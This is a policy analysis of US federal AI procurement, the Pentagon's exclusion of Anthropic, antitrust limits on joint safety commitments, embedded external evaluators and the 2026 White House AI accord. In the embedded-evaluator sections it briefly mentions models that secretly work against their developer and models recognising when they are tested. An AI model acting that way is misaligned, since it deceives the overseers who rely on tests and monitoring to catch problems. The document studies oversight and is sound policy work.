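The third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review their existing contracts and change those that didn't meet the requirements. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises suppliers to read the new clauses carefully, because they could lose the contract if they breach them.

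M-26-04 requires agencies to ask suppliers for a model card, system card or data card, which may report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. But the memo sets no minimum for those tests and specifies no result that would rule out a purchase.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed an AI contract clause on 6 March 2026. According to JD Supra (2026), the draft applied to GSA's contractors and to the AI companies whose models those contractors use. Companies had two weeks to comment. The draft covered data, neutrality and permitted use, and would have let the government use a purchased system for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over nearly the same wording a week earlier.

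GSA also runs USAi, a secure online platform where federal employees can try models before their agencies decide what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

In March 2026 GSA and CAISI agreed to improve testing on USAi. CAISI will choose benchmarks, interpret results and do hands-on tests, MeriTalk reports. The measurements will cover security, reliability and particular agencies' work, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI will also help write guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" (NIST, 2026). Deployment can mean a developer's release of a model to customers or the point when an agency's staff start to use it, perhaps months later. GSA's announcement refers to tests before agencies use a system. The agreement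 gives CAISI a role in purchasing but adds nothing to the testing that developers do before release.

The table also includes FedRAMP, a security approval for cloud services, and a Pentagon rule from January 2026.

| Requirement | Main concern | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Safety and rights in an agency's own high-impact uses | Before the agency uses the system |
| M-25-22 | Government data and dependence on one supplier | During the purchase |
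| M-26-04 | Political neutrality and accuracy | In new contracts and many existing ones |
| FedRAMP | Security | Before an agency uses the service |
| GSA's draft clause | Permitted use, data and neutrality | In the contract |
| USAi and CAISI's tests for it | Performance, reliability and security | Before an agency buys or uses the system |
| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule | Permitted use | In the contract |

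A developer could meet every one of these requirements with a model that had already been on public sale for months.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The fullest public record of how the relationship broke down is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

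The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its terms were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

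In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

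Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The Pentagon formalized the supply-chain designation on 3 March. By then GSA had taken Claude off USAi, and the Treasury and other civilian agencies were cutting off access too, although the dispute had nothing to do with their work.

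### Each side's case

Dario Amodei gave the Pentagon a practical reason for each limit. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law did not anticipate. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

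Hegseth replied publicly that the military needed "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and that the company wanted "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the government, made the formal case in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a black box in the hands of a hostile company that might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained about Anthropic's statements to the press and said one of its leaders had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they wanted an exception to its limits.

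Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, states the Pentagon's argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that commanders face when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The sabotage claim also weakened as the case went on. The government accepted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Yet the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it for operations. On 4 March,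 a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and said the two sides were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court suspended the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The court also held that openly insisting on a contract term did not fit the law in that case, which concerns an "adversary" that might secretly sabotage a system. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

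The appeals court in Washington heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

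The second law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic couldn't access the model after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It also decided that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She believed that this law, too, requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

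The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its contracts, but the California ruling blocks the wider ban. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

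### What rival suppliers accepted

Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised its concerns. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that eight companies later agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work off Claude.

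OpenAI's stated limits look similar to Anthropic's. In July, OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts ruled out domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted the same limits from OpenAI, the limits alone can't explain its objection to Anthropic.

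The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms may be who decides which uses are allowed. The contract extract that OpenAI published in February allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Under that wording, the Pentagon kept every use that its own rules permitted. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was hardly impartial. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much protection OpenAI's terms add.

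### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August. The designation put far more revenue at risk because it also affected contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

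The appeals court's ruling keeps some of that pressure in place. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A contractor can avoid this by choosing another model.

Even so, Anthropic kept its two limits, and in November it raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The government also wanted its product. In April, while the ban was in dispute, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using its Mythos model. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts and had no such model would have found it much harder to refuse.

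### How far the case bears on testing

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about limits on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to test less, withhold results or release a model sooner, and it runs its own tests before using a model. The case is therefore not direct evidence that government buyers discourage pre-release evaluation.

Anthropic's case shows that a large buyer can penalise a supplier for keeping a safeguard, and that rivals will take the business. This matters for testing because Anthropic based its refusal to drop the safeguard partly on what it had learned from training and testing Claude. A developer that finds its model unreliable for some task can forbid that use or leave the decision to the customer. If customers punish developers for forbidding uses, developers gain less by looking for such weaknesses. They may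 still want to know about them, but they have a commercial reason not to act on them.

The appeals court's reasoning also applies to safeguards built into a model. Part of the evidence against Anthropic was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The questions may well have triggered filters against biological misuse, which developers add when their tests suggest that a model could be dangerous. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can treat such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. A developer can reduce the risk of exclusion without making the public version less safe by selling the government a separate version with fewer filters, as Anthropic already does.

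Other parts of the government wanted more caution, as the June block on Mythos showed. A developer could reasonably conclude that the government welcomes safeguards against hackers and terrorists but resents those that limit the government itself.

### Evaluation as a condition of purchase

England's National Health Service (NHS) shows how a public buyer can ask for evidence before buying. NHS organisations use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria to check a product's clinical safety, data protection, security, ease of use and ability to work with other systems. For clinical safety, the supplier must provide a log of possible hazards and a written case that it has dealt with them. Every company competing for NHS customers has to do this work. Like M-25-21, the criteria don't cover whether the underlying model could help an attacker.

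The US government could set a similar condition for dangerous capabilities, such as an independent evaluation lasting at least four weeks. The timing would matter as much as the length, because a developer that only had to complete the evaluation before the purchase could release the model to everyone else first. To affect testing before release, agencies would have to refuse to buy models that were released without the evaluation.

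A developer probably would not delay a release for one contract. At a hypothetical profit margin of 20%, a $200 million contract would earn the developer $40 million. That would easily cover a $1 million audit, but not a delay that cost $100 million in profits from other customers. A condition that applied to every federal agency and contractor would put far more money at stake.

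## Joint commitments among rivals

A developer might refuse to test a model for four weeks while its rivals test for two, but agree to four weeks if they all did the same. Since 2025, AI companies have tried several ways of acting together, from testing each other's models to signing a pledge at the White House. An agreement on how long to test before release would most reduce the pressure to release early, but it is also the kind most likely to break American antitrust law, which prohibits companies from agreeing to compete less.

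### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic put models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, to bring out behaviour that ordinary pre-release tests might miss.

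The companies published their results in August. Models that reason in writing before they answer generally resisted jailbreaks well. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better overall than its own Claude Opus 4, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

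A rival can be a good tester because it has skilled staff and doesn't need the other company's fees. Anthropic's praise of o3 is easier to believe than praise from an evaluator OpenAI had hired, since Anthropic gained nothing by it. But if two companies tested each other every year, they might learn to be lenient.

The exercise couldn't have delayed a release, because every model in it was already available to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Each company also chose its own tests, and neither promised to act on the other's findings. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. They also had a commercial reason, since few companies want to show their next product to their closest rival.

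### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, which means a company can't defend them by arguing that they did some good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue.

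Two companies might agree not to release their next models before March so that both have time to test. Because this agreement would keep products off the market, a court could see it as a restriction on output, however good the reason. If each company decides separately to wait until March, there is no agreement and probably no antitrust violation.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines several kinds of cooperation. The table is a rough reading of his analysis, and the outcome of any case would depend on the details.

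| What rivals might agree to do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods or reports of accidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans | Each company still decides what to release and when |
| Write open standards for safety tests | Fairly low | The rule of reason usually applies to standards bodies |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | The tests could reveal a rival's plans |
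| Pause when a shared auditor fails any member's model | High, but arguable | One company's failed test stops another's work |
| Pause together or agree on release dates | High | The agreement restricts output |
| Set a minimum price for models with better safeguards | Very high | Courts condemn price fixing whatever its purpose |

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a joint pause called coordinated pausing. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate, add precautions and resume only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) finds no antitrust risk if a law requires the pause, little if each developer pauses voluntarily, and the most if the developers sign a contract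 with each other.

A shared auditor might reduce the risk if its tests were objective and it had no discretion over the result. Companies could go further and drop the promise to pause when another company's model fails. Each could instead separately hire the same evaluator and promise it at least four weeks with every new model. This would probably be safer than a joint pause, because no company's release would depend on another's. It would also be weaker, because any company could cancel its contract if a rival was about to launch.

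Legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from making joint commitments. An agreement might survive in court, but only after years of expensive litigation. A private plaintiff who wins can normally recover three times the damage suffered. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can also use the law as an excuse.

AI companies have one established place to cooperate, an industry non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share information, but Felstead found few public details about how the agreement works.

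Felstead proposes several reforms:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already gives joint research more lenient treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger and open to review.
- Congress could pass an exemption for sharing information about AI dangers, like the one it created for cyber threats in 2015.
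- The Justice Department and the FTC could restore and update their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- The Justice Department could encourage companies to ask for its opinion on a particular plan before they carry it out.

New guidelines would be quickest because they don't need Congress. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing the old ones. But guidelines wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or make an agreed pause lawful. Only the first reform deals directly with agreements to wait, which matter most for testing time.

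### From a letter to a lawsuit

In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The letter called on the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The signatories' account of the pressure is more credible because they worked at the companies. They appealed to the government, which could bind companies that would never sign a private agreement.

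Dario Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a developer, and then coordinate the pace of development. He also proposed that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman replied the same day that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei.

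OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's looks like a small race to the top. Anthropic made a public commitment, and OpenAI, its main rival, would have looked careless if it had refused to do the same. The promise also carries little antitrust risk, because admitting evaluators doesn't require anyone to release less.

Coordinating the pace of development is riskier. Amodei acknowledged this and suggested that the US government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before reassuring the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

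Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They rely mainly on the public exchange on 12 September as evidence of an agreement, but also cite the July letter.

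The plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The law draws much the same distinction, but the evidence described in the news reports looks thin. Four executives publicly supported a slower pace without naming a speed, a date or a model, and courts don't usually infer an agreement just because competitors act alike. Even a weak case can make executives more careful about what they discuss with each other, and Amodei's second step depends on such discussions.

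### Who has been let in

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedded evaluators. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack in July involved models at a much earlier stage. A final test also reveals little about how a company monitors its own agents, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the idea. Still, its argument fits the Hugging Face attack, which no test of a finished model could have caught.

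Embedding could also ease the shortage of time before a release. A team that already knows a company's systems can begin work during training, while an outsider with three days may spend much of that time learning how to use the model. Time was also short when two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's.

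Anthropic brought in a METR team on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

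METR still can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because its evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when an assessment requires them. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

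Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access at which evaluators would see less than METR does but could publish without approval.

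OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
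- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's board committee on safety will get the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

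The arrangements at the two companies differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts of past runs |
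| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions allowed | Redactions allowed; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because a developer's most capable model may never go on sale. Transluce could find a serious problem in such a model and tell OpenAI's board committee, but customers and rivals wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's public report.

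OpenAI's terms drew quick criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, noted that METR's work at the company would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

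The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more generous. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he praised the choice of organisations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, given Transluce's own description of its access. OpenAI had followed Anthropic's announcement with its own within a day, but two months later it still hadn't matched Anthropic on access.

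Outsiders could make this comparison because the organisations published their terms. Reuters reported that earlier in the autumn both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Public terms make it harder for a company to promise employee-like access and then provide less.

Anthropic compares its programme to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can release a model whatever METR concludes.

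### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

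1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

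The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contained no deadlines, but administration officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

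The deadlines help because outsiders can see whether each company has announced an auditor by the end of the year. But they don't require the auditor to have found anything, or even to have started, by then. Even the least demanding audit takes weeks, so an auditor hired in late December probably couldn't report before 2027.

The news report of the December meeting named no auditors. OpenAI said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. It isn't clear which of the two companies' evaluators, if any, will count as the auditor due by 31 December, since most have a narrower task than checking all of a company's controls.

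### How much the accord requires

The accord calls for an independent auditor, but each company chooses its own. The four layers don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or prevent a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. This resembles Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. The board committee might help if its members are independent of management, though they also have a duty to the company's owners.

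There is no common standard for external audits yet. One company could give a team of six several months inside its offices while another pays a consulting firm to spend two weeks reading its policies, and both could announce an external auditor by New Year's Eve. The minimum standards due in January may narrow the difference, but the White House described them as internal standards, so each company might write its own.

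The meetings on standards could lead to something better, such as a shared list of tests and a minimum time for running them. Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. A president's signature on a voluntary accord probably protects companies much less than a law would, because antitrust law makes allowances for companies that obey a legal requirement, and the accord isn't one.

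None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may hear nothing more. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further than the accord here. Even a short statement of what the auditor examined and concluded would let customers compare companies.

There is no penalty for breaking the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". The FTC might be able to act against a company that deceived customers about having an auditor, but not against one that truthfully reported a superficial audit.

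The four layers also don't require the auditor to finish before a model's release. A company could release a model in February, receive a critical audit in April and still have kept its commitments. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop new models either, which is why audits alone don't slow the race in Gan's model.

In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race itself would reduce the risks.

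Narayanan's argument is stronger as a case for letting companies choose their tests than as a case for omitting deadlines and publication requirements. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure dangerous behaviour, so a detailed standard written in 2026 could soon be out of date. But a rule that every company must give its auditor a month and publish a summary would leave companies free to improve the tests.

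The 2023 White House commitments give reason for caution about the accord's future. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that in November 2024, after Trump's election, only some of the 16 signatories said explicitly that they would keep to the commitments. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies may not keep a pledge after the president they made it to leaves office, though declining to comment doesn't prove that a company stopped testing.

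The new accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law "over time". Crowell & Moring notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes outside evaluation, and that California passed laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors.

### Companies outside the accord

Only six companies signed the accord, and they did not include Mistral in France or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The many businesses that build products on frontier models did not sign either, although the accord refers to companies "training and deploying" those models.

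For now, staying out of the accord probably brings little advantage, because the accord requires so little of its signatories. That would change if they all agreed to add, say, four weeks of testing before release. An outside developer six months behind them would still be five months behind when they released, but one that was two weeks behind could release first and keep its lead for two weeks. The signatories would then have to accept losing some customers or abandon the agreement.

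Chinese developers make this harder, since models such as GLM-5.3 could give attackers similar abilities during a long American delay. American law could set conditions for selling a Chinese model in the United States, but it couldn't easily stop people from downloading one released with open weights. The July letter called for a global effort partly for this reason, and governments would have to negotiate the third step in Amodei's essay.

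But competition from China is a weak reason to cut checks against accidents inside a company or leaks of customer data. The signatories could therefore agree on minimum standards for those checks first, without waiting for every developer worldwide to join.
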